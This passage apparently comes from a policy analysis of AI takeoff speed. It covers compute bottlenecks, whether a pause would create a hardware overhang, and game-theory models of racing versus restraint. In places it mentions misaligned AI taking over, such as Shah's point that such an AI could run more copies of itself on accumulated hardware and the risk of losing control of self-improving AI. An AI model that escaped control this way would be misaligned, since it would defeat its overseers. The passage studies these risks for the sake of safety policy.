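If this carried over to the leading developers' research, it would seriously weaken the bottleneck objection, since doubling the efficiency of experiments is worth as much as halving the time they take on the same chips. However, the quality of the final results relative to the best expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A takeoff would require AI to pull away from the experts, which it is doing much more slowly than it is reducing the time it takes to match them.

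Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. None contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either, so the problems may not have required new ideas.

The test also leaves out much of what research involves. Every problem came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The test also ran experiments one at a time on a single chip, while the leading developers run many large experiments in parallel.

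The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what would follow if their trend held for all of AI research. In the AI Futures Model, the trend raises the chance that better research judgement alone would produce an accelerating takeoff from 51% to 88%, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the trend makes progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, but only once AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people.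 Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

### Years or months

The table below shows how long software would take to improve a thousandfold on fixed hardware. For comparison, effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so chips and algorithms together deliver a thousandfold gain in three years. All cases assume that algorithmic efficiency initially doubles every 7.6 months and that λ is 0.6. The return to research is 2 when β is 0.3 and 1 when β is 0.6. A return of 1 is close to Tadepalli's estimate. "No bottleneck" means that extra AI researchers keep their full effect. "Hard ceiling" means that research runs at its top speed from the first day, so extra researchers add nothing and each doubling takes longer than the last.

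| Pace when AI takes over research | No bottleneck, β = 0.3 | No bottleneck, β = 0.6 | Hard ceiling, β = 0.3 | Hard ceiling, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times today's | 1 year | 2.1 years | 6.4 years | 26 years |
| 10 times today's | 3.5 months | 8 months | 1.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 30 times today's | 5 weeks | 2.5 months | 8 months | 2.6 years |

With scarce hardware, the thousandfold improvement takes years if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is about 0.7 or lower. Research can then reach at most about six times today's pace, and the improvement takes more than three years even with the lower value of β. With β at 0.6, it takes years even if research can reach 30 times today's pace. The improvement takes only months if automation raises the pace about tenfold at the start and either labour can freely replace compute or better algorithms reduce the compute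 needed for useful experiments as fast as they add researchers. A tenfold rise is possible because existing chips could run thousands of AI researchers. If the pace only triples at the start, the improvement takes a year or more even without a hardware bottleneck.

The choice between the columns matters more than anything else in the table, but it has the weakest evidence. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate supports the columns without a bottleneck, while their second supports those with a ceiling. TasteVal suggests that AI is learning to do more with each experiment, but its problems are far smaller than those that would settle the question.

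The shortest times are probably unrealistic because each round of improvement takes time. A thousandfold improvement requires about ten doublings, and fitting them into five weeks would leave three or four days for each. If each round doubles the level of software, a thousandfold improvement would take at least ten months with one-month rounds and at least two and a half years with three-month rounds. Rounds that achieved more than a doubling would shorten these times. Developers know how long their rounds take, and Ord suggests that governments might require them to report it.

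## Whether a pause would store up a sudden jump

Scarce hardware may fail to slow AI, so governments might instead order developers to stop training more powerful models for a few years. A common objection is that a pause would only postpone the progress and then release it all at once. The argument has four premises:

1. Hardware keeps improving and accumulating during the pause.
2. The pause ends suddenly.
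3. Developers can then use the backlog of hardware quickly.
4. The resulting jump is more dangerous than the steady growth it replaced.

The first three claims together imply that there would be a jump, and the fourth implies that the jump would make the pause a mistake. In a 2023 list of the points that would decide the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that a cap on training compute causes rapid progress later only if capabilities can catch up with their old trend and either governments lift the cap suddenly or developers evade it.

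### A three-year pause in numbers

The size of the backlog depends on what keeps growing during the pause. In the mildest case, developers return after three years with the same budgets, but chips have become cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, they can afford a training run 1.35³, or about 2.5, times as large as before the pause. In the most severe case, companies keep building data centres throughout the three years, and developers then go straight to the training runs they would have reached without the pause. If training compute would have grown 4.5-fold a year, those runs are 4.5³, or about 90, times as large as before the pause.

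Both rates are lower than current estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its range for training compute is four- to sixfold a year, which would put the most severe backlog at 64 to 216 times.

| What keeps growing for three years | Growth per year | Backlog |
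|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, lower rate | 1.35 times | 2.5 times |
| Performance per dollar, current rate | 1.49 times | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Training compute, lower rate | 4.5 times | 91 times |
| Training compute, current rate | 5 times | 125 times |

New chips would account for only part of a 125-fold backlog. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock of computing power grows about sixteenfold in three years. The remaining factor of eight would have to come from longer training runs or from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so a run that was back on trend after three years would cost 43 times as much as one today. Investors might hesitate to set aside that much money for an activity that was still illegal.

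Better algorithms could add to the jump, depending on what the pause forbids. If algorithms improve threefold a year, three years of research make each operation do the work of 27. If governments forbid all new frontier models but researchers keep improving algorithms on paper and in small experiments, the most severe backlog grows from 125 times to about 3,400 times in effective compute. Under a cap on the size of training runs, developers can use each improvement in the models they may still train. Most of the gain from algorithms then arrives during the pause, and lifting the cap releases mainly the gain from hardware.

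A reader of the AI Impacts list suggested that a cap might push developers towards efficient methods they would otherwise have neglected, and that some of these might work even better once compute became plentiful again. Stein-Perlman doubted this, because developers already have strong reasons to look for efficient methods, but was not confident.

### Precedents in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar jumps in the history of technology and found no good example. His search, described in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), covered several hundred graphs of technological progress from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. He looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped a technology's progress while its most important input kept improving, and unusually fast growth had followed.

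The land speed record came closest to a sudden jump after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and apart from a new record in 1947, it did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, someone put one in a car, and the record rose very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again.

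The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, with a steady trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. But the technology itself caused the pause, because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced exhausted ones. Heninger considered Prohibition too, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved greatly during those years, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

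Heninger offers three explanations. First, temporary bans tend to become permanent or to give way to strict rules. Biologists, for instance, halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and later resumed them under stricter guidelines. Second, a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. Third, an input may stop improving if a ban removes one of its main customers. Heninger still considers an overhang in AI plausible, but thinks progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one.

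This is good evidence that jumps after a pause are rare, but AI differs from most of these technologies because its main input gets cheaper so quickly. If brewing methods had improved by 2% a year, the backlog of improvements after thirteen years of Prohibition would have been less than 30%, too little to show up in alcohol consumption figures. At the rate AI chips are now improving, a backlog of that size would build up in eight months.

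The land speed record may also be a closer parallel than it seems. Jet engines kept improving because of demand from airlines and air forces, which didn't depend on racing cars. If governments stopped only the largest training runs, customers would still want chips to run existing models, and the 2026 shortage suggests they would buy all the chips factories could make. Heninger's point about lost customers applies much better to a pause that also restricted the use of AI.

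### How fast developers could use a backlog

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait for it. In its estimates, developers can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, or two to three for a very large one, and building a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five.

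If construction stopped during the pause, much of the supposed hardware backlog would still have to be built when the pause ended. Developers could buy better chips within months, but they would need years to build the data centres and factories for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

If construction continued during a pause, developers would only have to move chips from serving customers to training when it ended. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at 30% of its theoretical speed for 100 days, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, almost eight times the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. A developer with such a data centre could therefore train a much larger model within about four months of the end of the pause.

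Making the whole jump in one run might be unwise, however. Stein-Perlman points out that developers learn from each scale how to train at the next, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ operations a year earlier. If developers increased compute fivefold at each step and spent four months on training, testing and repairs before the next, they would use up a 125-fold backlog in a year instead of the three years the same growth would have taken without a pause.

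A pause need not be harmful even if progress fully catches up afterwards. Suppose that superintelligence is three years away on the present trend. Without a pause, people have three years to prepare with steadily improving models. With a three-year pause and a year of catching up, they have three years with today's models and then one year with improving ones. If a year with improving models is worth *v* years with today's, the pause provides more useful preparation when 3 + *v* is greater than 3*v*, or when *v* is below 1.5.

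| Time needed to use the backlog | The pause helps if a year with improving models is worth |
|---|---|
| No time at all | less than 1 year with today's models |
| 6 months | less than 1.2 years |
| 1 year | less than 1.5 years |
| 2 years | less than 3 years |
| 3 years (no catch-up) | any amount |

How fast developers use the backlog therefore matters more than how large it is. The table also depends on superintelligence being close. If it is ten years away, and developers catch up completely within a year after a three-year pause ends, superintelligence arrives on the same date as it would have without the pause. People gain no time and lose experience with models as they improve. But if superintelligence would have arrived during the pause, people gain time however quickly developers catch up afterwards.

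### The case that the jump would be worse

The strongest evidence for the objection concerns what extra compute could do once AI conducts AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this model, the takeoff lasts 18 months without a pause. Compute doubles every six months whether or not developers are allowed to use it for research, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

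Gan's formula implies that a one-year pause at the start would shorten the takeoff that followed to 11 months, and a three-year pause would shorten it to less than four months. If developers resumed with only 3.3 times as much compute, as in the mildest case at current rates, the takeoff would last about a year. So if construction continued during a long pause, there could be almost no time to react to a takeoff that would otherwise have left some.

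Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learned anything about safety during it. In Gan's model, part of the danger depends on how long people spend with AI at each level of capability. An early pause adds time with systems that are fairly safe, and the compute that builds up during the pause then gets developers through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk, because people would spend it with a dangerous system.

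This result depends on the model's assumption that advancing from one level to the next is equally dangerous however fast developers do it, which supporters of the overhang argument would reject. Gan acknowledges that if haste itself adds danger, the catch-up could cancel the benefit. Haste might add danger by leaving developers no time to investigate a fault before training the next model.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, but he recommends almost the opposite timing from Gan's example. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A late pause makes sense if researchers learn most from the most advanced models. Gan's example assumes that they learn nothing, which makes a late pause look much worse.

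Another objection to slowing AI, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that cheaper chips and better algorithms make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. Even if developers never rushed to train a larger model, the same system could run more copies of itself on the accumulated hardware. Shah also expects restrictions to fall mainly on companies that take safety seriously, while companies that dismiss the danger could escape the rules by presenting their products as ordinary software.

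Holding back one ingredient of progress can also let others build up. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* considers separate backlogs in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. It concludes that if powerful AI is close, a pause in software improvements could greatly raise the maximum speed of the takeoff.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that steady progress would be safer. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but it was still too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might likewise discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed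 a thousand smarter successors to run. There is plenty of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, whereas a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

If capabilities emerge at thresholds, a jump could happen even without a pause. But thresholds also make a large backlog of hardware more worrying, because one big training run could cross several of them before anyone had studied a model in between.

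They also question the value of experience. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intend. They see no reason why producing more such systems as early as possible would solve this. In the calculation above, they put *v* close to 1, which would make almost any delay worthwhile. AI Impacts puts it higher because it considers time near the end more valuable for safety work. This disagreement about *v* probably divides the two sides more than any disagreement about chips.

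### Whether the pause has to end suddenly

Many supporters of restraint do not want a temporary pause, and a permanent ban would never release a backlog. One critic, replying to *AI pause will likely backfire*, called the temporary pause a straw man because advocates want either lasting rules or a full stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, proposes postponing superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which could take decades.

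But nobody can guarantee that a ceiling on training would stay in place. Stein-Perlman lists several ways it could disappear: a government might let it expire, a court might strike it down, or news of a rival's progress might cause a panic. The longer a ban lasted, the larger the jump could be when it ended. If performance per dollar kept growing 1.49-fold a year, a ban that collapsed after ten years would let developers buy 54 times as much computing power as when it began, for the same money.

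In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith suggests planning for restraint that continues after the first pause, with developers needing approval at each new level of capability. He argues that it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the "dam breaks" and the old race resumes.

### Ways to shrink the backlog

The most direct remedy is to limit chip production as well as training. If factories could add only as much computing power each year from 2027 as they did in 2026, the world's stock would grow about threefold in three years instead of sixteenfold, based on Epoch AI's figures. The limit would also keep growth slower for a while after the pause ended, because a cancelled chip factory takes four to five years to replace.

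Limiting chip production would be expensive. Hospitals, software companies and everyone else who uses AI would compete for far fewer chips, although most of these users have no part in training frontier models. Chipmakers and the countries that host them would lose a great deal of income and would lobby to end the limit. The limit also wouldn't remove existing chips, which may be enough for a software-driven takeoff.

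Slower growth in compute could help keep an agreement alive, because it would leave the other parties more time to respond to a rival's secret work. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival six months behind a paused leader would at first need a year of secret work to catch up. After two years of growth in compute, it would need less than six months.

A ceiling on training that rises in steps would let developers use some of the new hardware as it became available. Stein-Perlman prefers this to a fixed ceiling that eventually expires. The table compares different rates of increase in the ceiling against a trend of fivefold growth a year.

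| Yearly rise in the ceiling | Time to reach 125 times today's training compute | Backlog if the ceiling disappears after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 125 times |
| 2 times | 7 years | 16 times |
| 3 times | 4.4 years | 4.6 times |
| 5 times (no restraint) | 3 years | none |

A smaller backlog therefore means a shorter delay. A ceiling that tripled every year would remove most of the jump, but it would postpone the same amount of training compute by only about 17 months. Models would also improve faster than the table suggests, because algorithms would improve while the ceiling rose. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a ceiling that doubled every year would let effective compute grow sixfold a year. Carlsmith suggests that limits on compute may have to become stricter over time for this reason. Governments would have to keep checking that developers stayed under the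 ceiling. A rise fixed years in advance might also come before researchers had made the next step safe.

Governments could instead adjust the limit as they learned more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes minimum shares of compute for particular uses, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Auditors would measure what the best models could do, and the government would change the shares accordingly. The government could begin with a pause by requiring developers to use all their compute for customers, then gradually allow them to use some for research.

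Under this scheme, customers would keep their AI services and developers their income. But that income would also pay for more chips, which developers could quickly switch to research if the rules collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls such unused potential "dry tinder" and worries that it could cause a very fast takeoff after an international agreement dissolved. Its remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, which would put each side's chips at risk if the agreement failed. This might discourage withdrawal, but it would leave valuable infrastructure open to attack.

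Carlsmith's stage-by-stage approval is a form of staged exit, in which developers can take the next step only after showing that it is safe. It would give researchers time with each new generation of models, which a sudden jump would take away. However, assessors would need to see how the models work. Governments might allow a domestic regulator to do this, but they would fear that an international one would leak their companies' methods to rivals.

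Very strict approval standards would also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. Carlsmith estimates that, if safe superintelligence would remove those dangers, each year of delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. The lower figure covers only threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics, while the higher one also includes ordinary deaths that superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause could easily meet this threshold but is less sure that decades would.

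A staged exit from a pause prevents a sudden jump only if all the parties keep to the stages. If one of them walks out, developers can use whatever hardware exists, so the size of the jump depends on how closely the ceiling on training compute has followed the supply of chips. If chip production stayed at its 2026 level, a ceiling that rose about 1.4-fold a year would keep pace with the stock of chips for the first three years. The amount of unused hardware would hardly grow, but at that rate developers would need about 14 years to reach the training compute that the present trend would bring in three.

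## When racing pays and when restraint does

A ceiling on AI development lasts only while each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two situations that look alike but need different remedies.

Suppose two countries can each race to superintelligence or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, racing lets it win, and if its rival races, racing avoids certain defeat. Both therefore race, although each would prefer that both hold back. Trust doesn't help, because a country that was sure its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

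In a stag hunt, a country does best by holding back if its rival does too. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. Joint restraint is stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Joint racing is also stable, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back. Trust that the other side will hold back can be enough for both to do so.

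The difference comes down to whether racing against a restrained rival is better or worse than joint restraint.

### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

Suppose that winning alone is worth 1 to a country, joint restraint is worth 0.5 to each side, losing to the rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −5 to both. If the rival holds back and racing causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, racing is worth (1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 1 − 6*p*. Racing is worth more than restraint only if *p* is below 0.5/6, or about 8%. A country that estimates a lower risk than that has a reason to race even if its rival holds back.

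The best choice against a rival that races depends on how much a second racer adds to the risk. The table assumes that a second racer raises the risk by half and that the two racers are equally likely to win.

| Risk with one racer / two racers | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% / 6% | 0.5 | 0.76 | −0.2 | 0.17 | Both race |
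| 10% / 15% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.33 | Both hold back, or both race |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1 | −1.15 | Both hold back |

At a 4% risk of catastrophe, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, or anywhere between about 8% and 15%, they face a stag hunt. At 20%, each should hold back regardless of what the other does. If a second racer added nothing to the risk, joint racing would be stable at any risk short of certainty, because a country that held back would face the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of winning.

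Even in the stag hunt, holding back is a gamble. At a risk of 10%, it is better than racing only if a country is at least 64% sure that its rival will hold back too.

The calculation also sets the risk of restraint at zero. If careful development still carried a 5% risk, a country would race against a restrained rival whenever it estimated the risk of racing at below 13%. The decision therefore depends on how much risk racing adds, which can be much less than the total risk from AI.

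Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out catastrophe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses alone falls behind. The formula omits misalignment, so no level of risk could make restraint worthwhile.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a shared disaster and finds the same three regions as the table, even though its two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. A firm developing at top speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

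If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)α. Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant once capability exceeds safety, the firms can't sustain the slower pace when that risk is below 5%. Between 5% and 15%, both all-out racing and the slower pace are stable, and above 15%, all-out racing is no longer stable. If safety research moved at four-fifths of top speed, these limits would fall to 2% and 6%, because the firms would give up less profit growth by slowing down.

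### How competition erodes safety

Developers also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

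A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The spread of capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. If μ is small, the teams are closely matched, and skipping a few precautions can decide the race.

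Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s*·*e* to the team, so it expects to gain ε·*s*·*e*/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when

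*s* = μ/(*n*·*e*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% probability of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the probability to 80%.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. Each team's safety level is *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability.

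If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

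The table gives the probability of disaster according to the model's formulas.

| Teams | Spread of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

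Halving enmity or doubling the spread of capability reduces the risk in every column. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and the spread is large. In that case, the winner of a big field is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging projects and building trust between them.

At full enmity, the model treats a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory, which seems wrong if the disaster is human extinction. The earlier example valued a catastrophe at −5 and losing at 0, which implies an enmity of only one-sixth. At that enmity, and with μ at 1, teams that know nothing take every precaution, whether there are two or five of them. But two teams still run a 43% risk of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and 16% if both know everything.

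### Why more information can raise the risk

A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when skipping a precaution would decide the race. Once it knows, it can take risks exactly when they are worth taking. In the table's third row, two teams without this knowledge take every precaution. If they learn each other's capabilities, then three times out of four the gap is small enough that the leader skips precautions.

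A safety warning can also reveal how far a developer has got. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure alerted defenders to protect their systems, but it also showed rivals what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a rival that speeds up if a warning convinces it that the sender is well ahead but still catchable. In the model, rewarding developers for publishing warnings produces more of them, but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. This doesn't mean that developers should keep quiet, because a developer whose only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too will publish only when the warning lowers the overall risk. Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's disclosure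 changed OpenAI's plans.

Knowing that a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that would each rather stop if the other did. Both may race until disaster if they learn of a rival's stop only after a long delay, but competition has a definite end point if they learn of it at once.

This result changes when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. Low trust then makes disaster certain, while high trust makes an endless race between two rational firms very unlikely. At intermediate trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until the other has stopped. Only much faster detection makes stopping stable again. Rivals may therefore do better to reveal whether they are keeping to a limit than all their capabilities, if checks can show one without the other.

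### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states choose whether to race or pause. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that wins after pausing never does. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

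Racing improves a state's chances, but by less when there is more technological uncertainty, σ. If two states are equally capable and only one races, it wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% of the time when σ is 0.2. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state prefers to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · *L* − 1

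If its rival races, the state still prefers to pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) · (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) · *L* − 1

In these formulas, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The table applies them to several cases.

| Case | Joint pause is stable if *C* is at least | Joint racing is stable if *C* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
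| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state ahead by 0.1, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| One state ahead by 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

In a winner-take-all race between equal states, a joint pause is stable only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Any leader who takes human extinction seriously would consider it worse than that. But joint racing also remains stable until the ratio reaches 8.9, so two states that already expect each other to race could keep racing even though it is against their own interests.

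A state with a lead is likely to win anyway, so it has less to gain from taking risks than the state behind. With a lead of 0.2 and a cost between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier, which is one reason for a leader to consider sharing its technology.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that one state still wins during a joint pause, and does so safely. Two equal states therefore each have an even chance of victory. This is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium, which would leave both without superintelligence. If a state valued a moratorium no more than losing a winner-take-all race, the harm from a catastrophe would have to be 5.7 instead of 1.6 for a joint pause to be stable. A state content with the present balance of power might value a moratorium more highly, which would lower the threshold.

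The threshold of 1.6 also depends on the 15% risk from racing, and would rise to 2.9 if that risk were only 5%. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. If *C* could not exceed 1, a joint pause between equal states in the table's first case would never be stable.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing growing concern about AI among experts, governments and the public. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This suggests that perceived risks are rising, but the polls are little evidence of how China's leaders see the danger, and none of the evidence shows whether the US or Chinese government has crossed a threshold. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is limited room for a moratorium at present.

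### The case for racing, premise by premise

Supporters of racing usually start from different beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct their case as four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who that is, and some rival is racing or soon will be. In 2024, a commission advising the United States Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake.

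The expected advantage of racing is that a country with AGI could run huge numbers of artificial workers, speed up research and turn its economic lead into a military one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a slight lead might not be enough. If AI improves through many small steps, a country might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because AI companies can't reliably stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. A desperate rival might also sabotage or bomb data centres.

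These obstacles don't rule out a decisive advantage, because a software-driven takeoff could open a large gap before a rival had time to respond. This is the strongest case for a decisive lead, but the winner would also be most likely to lose control of AI that improved this quickly.

Many supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian rival would use superintelligence to dominate the world permanently. This is a serious reason to avoid losing, but it matters less if the rival would hold back. If losing is worth −2 instead of 0 in the payoff example, a country would still prefer joint restraint to racing alone once the risk of racing exceeded 8%, because it can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But at a risk of 10%, it would need to be 92% sure of the rival's restraint before holding back itself, up from 64%. This fear is therefore a strong argument for checks on what the rival is doing,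 and it justifies racing only if those checks aren't good enough.

Racing does not guarantee that the preferred country wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for the United States: China might overtake it, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. Countries have no agreed way to measure AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides could believe they would win a confrontation. Nuclear states might also be quicker to fire in a crisis if they worry that AI could find their hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers.

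Rendall and colleagues are less certain about preventive war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk.

The assumption that a rival is already racing has weaker support. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium point to the head of Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan rather than a national strategy, but a government could adopt it quickly.

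Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing can be self-fulfilling, because it convinces the rival that restraint is hopeless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this some support. In each round, paired players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which gave a larger immediate payoff but could lead to losses later. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to make them take more risks.

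These patterns came from exploratory analysis, after the experiment's planned hypotheses had failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players took the unsafe move. If governments behave similarly, evidence of greater danger may restrain them less than evidence that their rival is holding back. But each player's unsafe moves endangered only that player, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to the risk of a shared catastrophe.

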